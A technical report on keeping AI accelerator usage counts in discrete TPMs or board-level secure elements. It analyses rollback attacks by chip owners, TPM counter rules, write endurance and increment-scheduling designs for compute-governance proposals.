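# Discrete TPMs and Board-Level Secure Elements as External Counters for AI Accelerators

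## Why an accelerator might keep its usage count on another chip

An AI accelerator is a processor for AI computation, such as a GPU or TPU, together with its memory and board. Several proposals for governing AI would have accelerators record their own use, such as the number of operations performed or licences consumed, so that a regulator, a treaty partner or the manufacturer could compare the record with the owner's reports. The record is of little use if it is lost in a power cut or if the owner can wind it back. It therefore needs a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase, in nonvolatile (NV) memory, which keeps its contents without power. Accelerators usually have no suitable memory on the processor, so one proposal is to keep the counter on a separate security chip on the circuit board.

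### A log that verifies with a job missing

Suppose an accelerator keeps its usage log on a flash memory chip beside it on the board. After each job, it adds an entry with the job's number, its operation count and a hash of the previous entry (a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes). It signs the result with a key that never leaves the processor. On Monday the log holds 40 entries. The owner clips an inexpensive flash programmer onto the memory chip and copies the contents to a laptop, then spends two weeks on a large training run that the rules require them to report. The accelerator records the run as entry 41, but the owner then switches off the power and writes Monday's copy back. When the accelerator restarts, it finds 40 entries with valid signatures and hashes, so it continues as normal. The next job becomes entry 41, and the log has no record of the two-week training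 run.

The owner of an accelerator could hide usage by replacing its log with an older copy. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes the general form of this rollback attack, in which an untrusted host replaces stored data with an older version that is also authentic. Signatures do not catch it, because a signature proves only who wrote the data and that nobody has altered it since. A hash chain also proves that the entries are in order with none missing from the middle. A copy of the log saved on Monday passes both checks, and it will keep passing them because neither the copy nor the key has changed. Encryption does not help, because the owner can copy data without reading it. Timestamps inside the entries do not help either, because a log that stops on Monday could also come from a machine that has been idle since then. An auditor who had already seen the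 hash of a later entry would notice the gap, but the owner controls whether the auditor receives that hash.

A monotonic counter c supplies the missing input. The accelerator raises c with each entry and accepts a log only if V(L(n)) holds and n = c. After the training run, c is 41 but the restored log has 40 entries, so the check fails. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes this method for protected programs on untrusted servers. The method requires that the counter's storage survive power loss and that the server be unable to interfere with the counter or with the messages between it and the program. The condition on messages is the hard one to meet with a counter on a separate chip, because the messages travel over wires that the owner can touch.

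If the counter rises only after a job finishes, an owner can cut the power between the two and be left with c = 40 and a 40-entry log, which passes the check without recording the job. Raising the counter before the job starts closes that gap, but an accidental power failure between the increment and the log write then looks just like a rollback. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* also warns about this kind of false accusation.

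### Why the number does not stay in the processor

Microcontrollers usually carry flash memory on the same silicon as the processor. Flash needs high programming voltages and extra manufacturing steps, which are hard to combine with the smallest transistors, and it is unlikely to advance beyond the 28 nm node, according to TechInsights' *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM*. Accelerators use much smaller nodes, below about 7 nm (Petrie, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025). They therefore usually lack rewritable non-volatile memory, and for now a usage count that changes often has to be kept on another chip. Later accelerators may not need an outside counter, because magnetic memory (MRAM) is reaching smaller nodes. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists automotive chips from TSMC and NXP with embedded MRAM at 16 nm, and Nenni's *Advancing Automotive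 Memory* (2026) describes a 128-megabit MRAM at 8 nm, also for cars.

Advanced chips have one-time-programmable memory, made of fuses or antifuses that a circuit can burn once and never restore. Burning one bit per step gives a monotonic counter with a fixed number of steps. Caliptra, an open design for the small trusted circuit at the base of a data-centre chip's security, uses fuses to stop anyone from loading old firmware, and CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* treats them as a tamper-resistant monotonic store. The firmware-version field in the CHIPS Alliance documentation is 128 bits wide, which allows 128 steps over the chip's life. That is enough for firmware releases but far too few for a log of jobs. The datasheet for OpenTitan Darjeeling, another open security block built into large chips, lists 16 KiB of one-time memory and no flash array.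 Even if all 16 KiB were free for counting, burning one bit a minute would use it up in 91 days.

### The candidate chips and the wires that reach them

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that holds keys, signs statements about a machine and stores small values under access rules. Under the TPM 2.0 standard, those values include counters that only an increment command can change. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, such as the NS350, which is listed in the certificate catalogue sec-certs and implements the TPM 2.0 library specification.

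A firmware TPM offers the same commands but runs as software on a security processor inside the main chip. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PC industry has largely moved to this type, partly because it may cost less. The paper also describes a weakness that matters for storing a counter. The firmware TPMs of AMD, Intel and Microsoft have no nonvolatile memory, so they keep their state in an external flash chip, encrypted and protected against alteration. An attacker can save that encrypted state and put it back later, as the owner did with the usage log. Newer PCs therefore rely on the Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC), a standard from the industry body JEDEC for authenticated counters inside the flash chip. An accelerator with a firmware TPM would still need an outside counter.

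A secure element, such as the chip in a payment card, is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and often counters. Its command set is simpler than a TPM's.

Such a chip connects to a processor over a bus, which is a set of wires and the rules for using them. SPI has a clock line, a select line and one data line in each direction. I2C has two wires that several chips share by address. LPC is an older PC bus that some discrete TPMs use. None of the three encrypts or authenticates traffic by itself, so the messages must carry any proof that a reply is genuine. The usual proof is an HMAC, a keyed hash. The sender hashes the message with a secret key and attaches the result, and a receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and compares. The HMAC on an old reply stays valid, as a signature would, so the accelerator must put a fresh random value in each request and reject any reply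 whose HMAC does not cover it.

The chip's location affects how hard it is for the owner to tamper with the count. Many servers already have a TPM on the motherboard, and an accelerator could reach it through the host's driver and operating system. This needs no new hardware, but every message passes through software that the owner controls, so the owner can drop, delay or replay messages without physical tampering. The owner can also move the accelerator to another server, which has a different TPM and a different count. The alternative is a secure element on the accelerator's own board, wired directly to the processor. Messages then bypass the host's software, and the owner has to tap or cut connections on the board to interfere with them. The manufacturer has to pay for an extra part on every board and cannot easily add it to boards already sold. The chip can connect through standard interfaces,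 and OpenTitan Darjeeling, for example, has SPI and I2C ports that could drive it.

### What governance proposals ask of the counter

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes using monotonic counters to total the arithmetic operations a chip has ever performed and to track licence activations. Each licence would carry a sequence number, and comparing it with the counter would expose a licence that the owner presents twice or out of order.

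Operations arrive too fast to record one by one in flash, which is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running total in SRAM, fast memory that loses its contents without power, and copying it to flash at intervals such as once an hour. A capacitor would hold enough charge to save the last value when power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner who cut the power every 59 minutes would leave no record of any work. Their other option is to round the count up at each start. If the rounding covers a full backup interval, any error counts against the owner, who loses up to an hour of credit per restart. For rare events such as licence activations, they suggest burning fuses in sequence.

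They name flash as the likely store for the usage count but do not settle whether it would share a die, a package or only a board with the processor. Elsewhere in the same work they raise two possibilities, ordinary flash inside a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply and a trusted component outside the AI chip, either of which would be compatible with a board-level counter.

The offline licensing proposed in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) comes closest to the rollback example. A chip halts unless it holds an unused licence signed by a regulator. The sample licence permits 10^15 clock cycles, a little under eight days at 1.5 GHz. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any it has already used, so it must store the highest number used. Petrie notes that signing this record would not stop an owner from reloading an earlier one,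 and suggests keeping it in the chip's spare fuse memory, perhaps tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence uses up one of 100 bits, licences must last about 18 days each to cover five years of service. But the unused part of a licence is lost at power-off, so longer licences waste more at each restart. A rewritable counter would ease both the limit on the number of licences and the loss at restart, which is a fair part of the case for an external chip.

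The same proposal has a fallback that needs no local record. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data and waits for the regulator to sign it. Petrie's 2025 design builds on this idea by placing thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each circuit starts with no allowance at power-up and accepts only a licence for its own fresh 128-bit random number. A variant without random numbers stores a licence count in about 2,000 antifuse bits, enough for daily licences over five years. The random-number method can work for an off-switch, which only has to establish that permission is current. However, it does not give a lifetime usage total, and the owner must obtain new authorisation after every power cycle.

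*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and places on-chip metering in the "requires R&D" tier. It compares three architectures: the small distributed circuits just described, a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, and the performance counters that accelerators already have. Ansari considers the performance counters weakest against an adversary because firmware interfaces can reach them, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them. The comparison covers where the counting would happen but not where the total would be stored when the power is off. Only Petrie's designs specify where to store it, and they use fuses on the accelerator itself.

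### The owner as adversary

*Beyond Training* (2026) criticizes most of the literature on governing AI systems in use for assuming a cooperative operator, and so failing to separate whether a mechanism can be deployed from whom it can be deployed against. The same criticism applies here. For a usage counter, the relevant adversary is the accelerator's owner, who lawfully holds the board and has the time to work on it at a bench. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, uses "adversary" in this sense, for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, including a company evading regulation. This is an unusual adversary for security hardware because, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, work on chip security has largely aimed to protect users from others, whereas here the users may be the attackers.

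CNAS distinguishes three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery, so even a motherboard TPM might be enough if interfering with it took real effort and risked exposure. In a covertly adversarial context, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. An owner of this kind will probe the bus on a spare board, and much depends on whether the attack leaves marks that an inspector could find. Clipping a probe to a chip's legs may leave no marks. In an openly adversarial context, attackers spend very heavily and do not mind discovery, so removing the counter chip or cutting it open to extract its key is an ordinary attack.

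CNAS warns that commercial security features are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari argues that the goal should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspection, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Such evidence helps only where inspections take place. Petrie gives priority to attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply across thousands of chips. By that standard, an attack that needs a laboratory for the first board but only a few dollars of wire for each later one is serious despite its high initial cost.

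To work against such an owner, an external counter must meet four requirements. First, it must increment often enough, because the owner may be able to hide any work done between two increments. Second, it must last. Over five years, hourly increments come to 43,800 writes and one a second comes to about 158 million, so counting faster can wear out the counter. *CRISP* (2024), a storage-protection design for cloud computing, rejects TPM counters as slow and short-lived. Third, its replies must be authentic. The accelerator needs proof that the number came from a counter chip just now, and that no device on the wires changed or replayed it. Fourth, the replies must come from the right chip, since an owner could solder in a second genuine secure element with a low count, and its replies would also be authentic. Preventing this requires pairing, which fixes, normally at manufacture, the one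 counter chip that a given accelerator will accept.

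## What the specifications promise: TPM and secure-element counters

The TPM 2.0 standard has strict rules to keep its 64-bit NV counters from decreasing, but it leaves increment speed and memory lifetime largely to the chip maker. It also gives considerable power over the counters to the machine's administrator, who in this setting is the adversary.

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the TPM standard as a library and a set of platform profiles. The library defines everything a TPM can do, and each profile sets what is mandatory on one kind of machine, according to Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists Version 185, from March 2026, as the latest library, and the PC profile has reached version 1.07. Makers of discrete TPMs generally build them for PCs and servers, so the PC profile's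 minimums are a fair guide to what a designer can buy, even for an accelerator board.

### How a counter starts, and starts again

A TPM divides its user storage into indexes, which are numbered areas, each with its own type, attributes and access rules. A caller creates a counter with the command TPM2_NV_DefineSpace, choosing the counter type and a size of eight bytes. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), only the command TPM2_NV_Increment can then update the counter, and each call adds one.

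No command writes a chosen number into an NV counter, so an accelerator cannot copy a running total into one every hour, the method O'Gara and colleagues suggest for flash. It could instead increment the counter once per unit of use, such as a minute of computation, or it could put the total in a signed log entry and increment the counter once per entry. The second method needs far fewer writes and uses the counter only to prove that the log is the latest one.

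A newly defined counter has no value and cannot be read until it is first incremented. The standard starts a redefined counter above its old value, so the owner cannot reset a counter from 500 to 1 by deleting it and defining it again. *NV Indexes*, by Arthur, Challener and Goldman, gives the rule in its simplest form: the first increment begins from the largest value that any counter has ever had on that TPM, including deleted counters. Android's *NV Increment*, a copy of the standard's reference code from 2014, likewise takes an initial value for an unwritten counter and then adds one.

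Suppose a TPM holds counter A at 500 and counter B at 40. If the owner deletes A and defines it again, its first increment gives 501, so the value the accelerator reads still rises. If the owner deletes and redefines B instead, its first increment also gives 501, skipping 460 values. The skip is harmless because the counter only has to rise, and the TPM can store one maximum instead of the last value of every deleted counter.

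Version 184 of the library guarantees less than this. The Trusted Computing Group requires only that a new counter start above any value held by an earlier counter with the same Name, which is a hash of the index's public description. That description covers the index's number, attributes, access policy and size. According to a note, the reference code instead keeps the largest count of any deleted counter. If the owner deletes B but keeps A, and no other counter has ever been deleted, a TPM that follows the reference code restarts B at 41. On a TPM that meets only the minimum requirement, redefining B with a different policy changes its Name, so the new counter might start at 1.

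An accelerator that identifies its counter only by index number could accept that new counter and a matching old log. It should also check the Name, because a counter with the old Name cannot restart at a low value and a counter with a different Name fails the check. Arthur and colleagues describe the same defence against an attacker who replaces an index that controls the use of a key. These rules apply only within a single chip, so pairing is still needed to guard against a swapped TPM.

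### Who can raise, delete or disable the counter

The standard defines several kinds of authority over an index. Owner authorisation is a secret that the TPM's administrator holds. Platform authorisation belongs to the machine's manufacturer and its firmware. The index can also have its own password or a policy, a set of conditions that the TPM checks before it runs a command. The creator of the index chooses which of these authorise reads and which authorise writes, and an increment counts as a write. The command-line tool *tpm2_nvincrement(1)*, from tpm2-tools, lets a user authorise an increment as the owner, as the platform or through the index itself.

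Being able to raise the counter gives an accelerator's owner no direct way to hide work, since extra increments make the log look too short. But the owner could blame a missing entry on a stray increment, so it is safer to let only the accelerator raise the counter. A signature policy like the one Arthur and colleagues describe would enforce this. The TPM issues a random value, the key holder signs it, and the TPM checks the signature before accepting the write. The accelerator would hold the signing key. Because the policy is part of the Name, the owner could not replace it with a weaker one unnoticed.

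Who can delete a counter depends on who created it. Owner authorisation is enough to delete an index that the owner created, but an index created by the platform needs platform authorisation. The creator can also set the TPMA_NV_POLICY_DELETE attribute, which makes the ordinary delete command fail, according to Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). A special command can still delete the index, but only if the caller satisfies the index's policy. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) mentions this attribute for factory-installed certificates that nobody can delete. An accelerator maker could protect a counter in the same way.

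Clearing a TPM, which an administrator might do before selling the machine, removes the owner and deletes the indexes that the owner created. Indexes created by the platform survive. The Trusted Computing Group explains that, for indexes that control the TPM's general-purpose pins, an owner's settings disappear because the next owner may have different security requirements, while the manufacturer's settings should remain. A usage counter has to be an index created by the platform, or the accelerator's owner can delete it by clearing the TPM.

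Deleting the counter does not itself reduce the count, but it can let the owner pass off an old log as current. If the accelerator's firmware responds to a missing counter by creating a new one and adopting whatever log is in flash, the owner can restore an old log, delete the counter and restart the accelerator. Recovery from a missing counter therefore has to involve someone other than the owner, such as the manufacturer.

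Platform authorisation is also only as safe as the firmware that holds it. In one example from Arthur and colleagues, software that runs early in the boot process has the platform authorisation and later software does not. This keeps a motherboard TPM's platform authorisation from the operating system, but not from an owner who can replace the boot firmware. If the TPM is on the accelerator's own board, the accelerator's firmware can take the platform role. The owner would then have to defeat the accelerator's secure boot or get a command to the TPM over the bus before the firmware does.

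An owner who cannot change the count may still be able to make it unavailable. The TPM library specification has one switch that disables every index the owner created and another for those the platform created. Repeated wrong passwords can also trigger a lockout, although the creator of an index can exempt it, which Arthur and colleagues consider reasonable when the password is a strong secret. The standard protects the counter's value but does not guarantee that the counter will respond. An accelerator must therefore stop work when it gets no reply, so faults on the bus will also interrupt the owner's work.

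A TPM "extend" index could also strengthen a usage record. It stores a running hash, so it can commit to the contents of a log as well as its length. Arthur and colleagues give the example of a certificate authority that adds a hash of each certificate it signs, then later recomputes the chain to check the log on disk. Unlike a counter, an extend index goes back to zero when somebody deletes and redefines it, so its protection depends on who can write to it.

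The other feature is a key whose policy depends on a counter. Arthur and colleagues describe one that works only while the counter equals a stated value, so the next increment revokes it. A licensing scheme could use such a key to make the TPM itself invalidate an old licence, provided the accelerator needed the key to keep running.

### Orderly counters and the jump after a power cut

A TPM writes an ordinary NV counter's value to nonvolatile memory at each increment. An orderly counter, which Arthur and colleagues call a hybrid counter, keeps recent increments in volatile memory. The TPM updates its nonvolatile copy only when the host warns that power is about to go (an orderly shutdown) or when the two copies differ by a set amount called MAX_ORDERLY_COUNT. iPXE's *Tpm20.h File Reference*, which documents a header file based on an early revision of the library, allots eight bits to this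 number, giving a value of 255. A caller can query a TPM for the value it uses.

If the power fails without warning, the recent increments are lost. Trusted Computing Group requires the TPM to compensate at the next start as follows:

count after restart = nonvolatile copy OR MAX_ORDERLY_COUNT

With a value of 255, the bitwise OR sets the lowest eight bits of the count to 1, which moves the count to the top of its block of 256. That is the highest number the counter could have reached without another write to nonvolatile memory, so the count may skip ahead but never falls. The table shows a counter last written to nonvolatile memory at 1,024.

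| Event | Count the TPM reports | Nonvolatile copy |
|---|---|---|
| Six increments after the last write | 1,030 | 1,024 |
| Power cut and restart | 1,279 | 1,024 |
| One more increment | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Second power cut and restart | 1,535 | 1,280 |

The first power cut adds 249 increments that never took place. Further cuts would add nothing until the next increment, because the lowest eight bits are already all 1.

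The jump is a serious problem if the log must have one entry per counter increment. After the first restart in the table, an honest log has 1,030 entries and the counter stands at 1,279. The counter would also stand at 1,279 if the accelerator had run 255 jobs since the last write and the owner had then restored the log to its state at the start of the block. If an auditor accepts the gap, the owner can repeat this in every block by cutting the power once each time, and as few as one job in 256 would have to appear in the log. Rejecting the gap means treating every power failure as possible cheating.

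Orderly counters are better suited to a plain total of use. There the jump works like O'Gara and colleagues' proposal to round the count up at each start, since the error always overstates the owner's use. The 249 extra increments add about four minutes to the total if each stands for a second of computation, and more than ten days if each stands for an hour.

The rule also leaves room for a mistake by the chip's maker. Suppose a clean shutdown leaves the nonvolatile copy at 1,030. A TPM that waited until the volatile copy was 255 ahead could reach 1,284 without writing. A power cut at that point would restore the count as 1,279, which is five too low. To avoid this, the TPM has to write whenever the lowest eight bits roll over to zero, and the reference code treats that rollover as a special case. The library separately forbids a counter from returning below a value it has already reported,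 so a TPM with this fault would break the standard. A buyer could test for the fault by incrementing the counter a few hundred times and cutting the power.

### Write limits and endurance

A TPM may protect its memory from wear by refusing writes that come too quickly. It then returns the library's warning code TPM_RC_NV_RATE, and the caller can retry the command later. The standard lets manufacturers choose the rate at which refusals begin. If an accelerator raises its counter before each job, every refusal delays a job. On a motherboard TPM, other software could cause this delay by using up the permitted writes.

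Arthur and colleagues recommend the orderly type for frequent writes, because volatile memory does not wear out. With a block of 256, an orderly counter incremented once a second for five years would need roughly 616,000 nonvolatile writes, plus a few for shutdowns and restarts. The designer must therefore choose between wear and the uncertainty that follows a power cut.

In the December 2025 release candidate for version 1.07 of its PC profile, Trusted Computing Group requires a TPM to have at least six counter indexes, two of which must support the orderly type. This requirement applies when the TPM reaches the computer manufacturer, and indexes already defined may reduce the number left. Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), which corrects the published version, lists no change to these requirements. Six counters are more than enough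 for one accelerator, which needs one or two. They could be too few on a server where eight accelerators share the motherboard's TPM and each needs its own counter, although a TPM may support more than the minimum.

The profile is much weaker on endurance. The Trusted Computing Group states that TPM specifications do not define a required lifetime for the memory, because it depends on temperature, voltage and the machine around the chip. The profile describes endurance as a minimum amount of data that a TPM must be able to write over its life, but the numbered requirements that follow cover capacity (at least 68 indexes and 11,026 bytes of index data), not the number of writes. A TPM could therefore meet these requirements and still wear out early if a counter is incremented every minute.

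A board designer has to get the endurance figure from the maker, along with the conditions it applies to. Accelerator boards run hot, so a figure measured at room temperature could overstate how long the counter will last. SEALSQ's *QVault TPM 185 Technical Datasheet* (2026), for a TPM built to the newest library specification, covers operation from −40 to 105°C and from 1.62 to 3.60 volts. Measurements of speed and wear can partly fill the gaps in the standard.

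The profile also optionally lets a TPM use a separate memory chip attached to its pins. This memory would be a poor place for a usage counter because rollback protection is optional for the data in it. The Trusted Computing Group also warns that counters might be incompatible with external memory, because the TPM must start each new counter from the highest value already in use. The requirement for six counters still applies when the external memory holds other indexes.

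### Secure elements

Secure elements have no common library of this kind. Microchip's ATECC608, Infineon's OPTIGA Trust M and NXP's SE05x family all offer monotonic counters, but each maker sets its own commands, limits and access rules. A usage log needs only one counter, so the number available is seldom a constraint. The counter's maximum value and write endurance matter more, because the lower of the two determines how long it lasts. A chip may spread its writes over many memory cells, so the counter can outlast the rating for a single cell.

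The table shows how long a counter would last at three rates if it stopped after a given number of increments. The first two limits are round numbers chosen for the calculation, not ratings of the chips named above. The third is the capacity of a 32-bit counter.

| Increments before the counter stops | One an hour | One a minute | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 years | 69 days | 28 hours |
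| 1 million | 114 years | 1.9 years | 12 days |
| 4.3 billion (32 bits) | 490,000 years | 8,200 years | 136 years |

Over a five-year service life, 100,000 increments are enough for a record every hour but not every minute. A 64-bit TPM counter incremented once a second would take more than 500 billion years to run out, so only memory wear can limit it.

A low limit also makes the counter easier to sabotage. If the chip accepts increments from anything on the bus, a device that sends 1,000 a second could use up a limit of one million in about 17 minutes, provided the chip's memory can keep up. The accelerator would then have to stop permanently or carry on without a counter. An owner might use up the counter deliberately, hoping that the manufacturer would let the accelerator carry on. Requiring authentication for increments prevents this.

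Replies need authentication too. An authenticated read after each increment is enough to reveal whether a device on the wires has discarded the increment. TPMs and secure elements use different kinds of authenticated session, and a designer should check that the session covers counter commands as well as commands that use keys.

### What certification adds

Makers can have a TPM evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against a published set of requirements. For TPMs, those requirements are set out in a protection profile, Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2021). It requires assurance level EAL4 with a stronger vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.4, in which the laboratory looks for ways to break the product and judges whether it resists attackers of "moderate" potential. That rating is based on factors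 such as time, skill and equipment, and the scale has one higher level. Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) is version 2.0 of the same document.

This is useful evidence that the TPM can resist an owner with modest means who wants to change the number inside the chip, but weaker evidence that it can resist the openly adversarial owner in CNAS's scheme. The evaluation covers the TPM's hardware, firmware and user guidance, but not the accelerator or the wires on its board. A certified TPM may come with a platform certificate, in which a manufacturer vouches that the chip is physically bound to a particular machine. Because that certificate is signed at the factory, it cannot show that the chip is still there after the owner has worked on the board.

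Much of a counter's behaviour also depends on code that the library does not contain. The Trusted Computing Group's commands call a separate, implementation-dependent library to access nonvolatile memory. In Android's copy of the 2014 reference code, even the check for whether that memory is available is left to a platform-specific function. If the power fails halfway through a write, the maker's code must recover either the old count or the new one. An owner at a bench can cut the power mid-write thousands of times, so buyers should ask whether the maker or the evaluation laboratory has tested repeated power cuts.

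Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026) records a flaw in every version of the TPM reference code up to 184. An attacker with elevated privileges on the machine, which an accelerator's owner normally has, could obtain a credential for a false TPM key and use that key to forge statements from the TPM. The owner could then send a low count to a regulator who relies on signed counter readings, and the signature would appear to come from a genuine TPM even though the real counter stayed correct. Whether a particular chip has the flaw depends on how much of the reference code its maker used and whether the maker has issued a fix.

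## Measured speed and wear, and what they allow an accelerator to record

The TPM standard leaves write speed and endurance to the chip maker, so a board designer has to rely on measurements and datasheets. Researchers quote a life of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes for a TPM counter. Over five years, that allows one increment every two to nine minutes. An accelerator could use such a counter to protect a log from rollback, but not to record every second of work or every short job.

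### One source behind two sets of figures

*CRISP* lists a TPM counter as taking about 25 ms to write and 15 ms to read, and lasting 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) gives the same lifespan but a much lower speed, about 10 increments a second, or 100 ms each. The paper's system, PALÆMON, supplies secrets to protected programs on untrusted servers.

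Both works cite Strackx and Piessens's *Ariadne* (2016), a method for preserving a protected program's state, designed to make the best use of memory that wears out. Neither work tested a TPM. Gregor and colleagues timed only Intel's SGX counters, and *CRISP* used a simulated counter of another type in its experiments. The matching endurance figures are therefore a single piece of evidence, now ten years old. Neither work names the chips behind the figures or describes the test that wore them out.

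The speeds are harder to reconcile, since 25 ms per write would allow 40 increments a second, yet both works cite *Ariadne* for their figures. The two speeds could describe different chips, or one could describe a single write and the other a long run of increments, which can be slower because a TPM may reject writes that come too quickly. The disagreement matters little for a usage counter, because wear is the tighter limit. Even at 10 increments a second, a counter that lasts 1.4 million writes would wear out in 39 hours.

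### Evidence from newer chips

Few timings of counter increments on current TPMs have been published. *Chimera* (2026), a design for restoring replicated servers after a crash, still relies on older work for its claim that hardware counters take tens of milliseconds and allow a limited number of writes.

The closest recent measurement is in a September 2024 Linux kernel mailing-list thread, *[regression] significant delays when secureboot is enabled since 6.10*. On an Infineon SLB9670, a TPM 2.0 chip, adding a measurement to one of the TPM's registers took 6 ms without session protection. With protection, the same command took 24 ms and the whole operation took 149 ms. A developer thought kernel changes could cut that total to 61 ms. The test did not involve a counter, and those registers reset at power-up, so the command need not write to nonvolatile memory as an increment must. Still, the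 results suggest that authenticating a command can take as long as the nonvolatile write. An accelerator that increments a counter once every few minutes could easily tolerate either delay.

The chip maker ST rates the memory of its ST33TPM12I2C, an older TPM 1.2 chip, at typically 500,000 erase and write cycles at 25°C. The same datasheet guarantees the monotonic counter for seven years. The TPM 1.2 standard required a chip to support only one increment every five seconds. If the guarantee holds at that rate, it covers about 44 million increments, or 88 times the memory's rating, so the chip must spread its writes over many cells. The counter could then take an increment every four seconds for five years, which would make the range from *Ariadne* far too pessimistic for this chip. A buyer would need ST to confirm what increment rate the guarantee covers and whether it still holds on a hot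 accelerator board.

ST's datasheet for the ST33KTPM-IDevID, a current chip, advertises highly reliable flash memory with error correction. Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx* (2024) gives an operating life of 10 years at an average ambient temperature of 55°C, but its table of operating conditions has no limit on writes, and a designer cannot work out from the operating life alone how often the accelerator may write.

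The Infineon chip can also hold as many NV counters as fit in its 51 kilobytes of memory. An accelerator could in principle rotate its increments among several counters and add up their values. This would extend their combined life only if the chip kept the counters in different memory cells and did not already spread writes between them. Without a firm figure from the maker, the cautious choice is to plan for 300,000 writes, because an owner with thousands of boards will have some with weak chips.

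### What the accelerator can afford to record

The shortest safe interval between increments is the service life divided by the endurance. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a counter that lasts 300,000 writes allows one increment every 526 seconds, or about nine minutes, and a counter that lasts 1.4 million writes allows one every 113 seconds.

The amount of work in an interval depends on the accelerator. NVIDIA's B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations a second, according to the company's figures. The table uses that peak rate, which real workloads do not reach.

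| One increment every | Time to 300,000 writes | Time to 1.4 million writes | Most operations a B200 can do between increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3.5 days | 16 days | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Minute | 208 days | 2.7 years | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| 10 minutes | 5.7 years | 27 years | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Hour | 34 years | 160 years | 8.1 × 10^18 |
| Day | 821 years | 3,800 years | 1.9 × 10^20 |

A nine-minute interval covers up to 1.2 × 10^18 operations. Ten thousand B200s at peak speed would take about 51 days to perform 10^26 operations. If each lost one nine-minute interval from its record, about 0.01% of the run would be missing. The interval is therefore short enough for recording a large training run, provided the owner cannot make the accelerator lose intervals repeatedly.

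The counter can sustain one increment per job only if jobs average at least nine minutes. Training jobs often run for days, but an accelerator that answers users' requests may handle many each second. At ten increments per second, the counter would fail within 8 to 39 hours.

The accelerator can still keep detailed records if it does not raise the counter for each one. It could write a log entry to ordinary flash every second, chain the entries by hash, and raise the counter every ten minutes. A signed entry containing the new count and the latest hash would anchor the previous 600 entries. Only entries written since the last anchor would remain exposed to rollback. The flash also wears, but the designer can choose a large, replaceable chip because the log needs no protection beyond the signatures and the anchor.

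The same method can protect many separate counts. Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects*, showed how to build a very large number of virtual counters on an untrusted machine with one TPM. An accelerator could use this to keep separate totals for each customer or type of work, all in one signed table that includes the hardware count.

Licence numbers need even fewer writes. Under Petrie's offline scheme, daily licences would need 1,826 increments over five years, or 0.6% of the lowest endurance figure, and hourly licences would need 15%.

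Sharing a chip reduces these margins. If eight accelerators in a server each keep a counter on the motherboard's TPM, and all eight counters wear the same pool of memory, each accelerator can write only once every 70 minutes at the low end of the endurance range and once every 15 minutes at the high end. Orderly counters allow more frequent increments. An orderly counter incremented every second for five years needs roughly 616,000 nonvolatile writes, which is within the published endurance range, so some chips might last and others might not. The count would still jump after a power cut.

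### Charging for the next interval in advance

If an accelerator raises the counter after every nine minutes of work, an owner who cuts the power after eight minutes and 50 seconds keeps nearly all of that work off the record, and can do the same after every restart. *Chimera* describes a similar weakness in servers that save their state first and increment afterwards. The owner loses some working time, because they must save the job's progress before each cut and then wait for the machine to restart. If a restart takes three minutes, the accelerator still does useful work about 75% of the time. With a counter that rises every 113 seconds, this falls to just under 40%. A shorter interval therefore slows the hidden work, but the owner can still hide all of it.

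Counting each period of work before it starts removes the benefit of cutting the power. The accelerator raises the counter, waits for an authenticated reply that confirms the new value, and only then works for up to nine minutes. If the owner cuts the power after one minute, all nine have already been counted, and the next start adds another nine. Cutting the power can therefore only make the record overstate the work done. For an honest owner the error is small. One power failure a week for five years would add at most about 39 hours, or less than 0.1% of the period.

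If the log must match the counter, the accelerator must also update them in the right order. It can first write a signed entry reserving interval 41, then raise the counter from 40 to 41, then start work. If the power fails between the first two steps, the log is one ahead of the counter. An old log can only be behind, so the accelerator can safely raise the counter and continue. If the power fails during the work, the log and counter both stand at 41, and the whole interval still counts as used. Raising the counter first would risk a false accusation, because a power failure before the entry was written would leave the log behind the counter, as an old log would be.

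PALÆMON goes further and needs only one hardware increment each time it starts. Gregor and colleagues store a version number in the system's encrypted database and require it to equal the hardware counter at startup. PALÆMON then raises the counter before it accepts any request, so the stored number stays one behind until a clean shutdown updates it. After a crash the numbers do not match and the system refuses to restart, because its designers chose to treat every crash as an attack.

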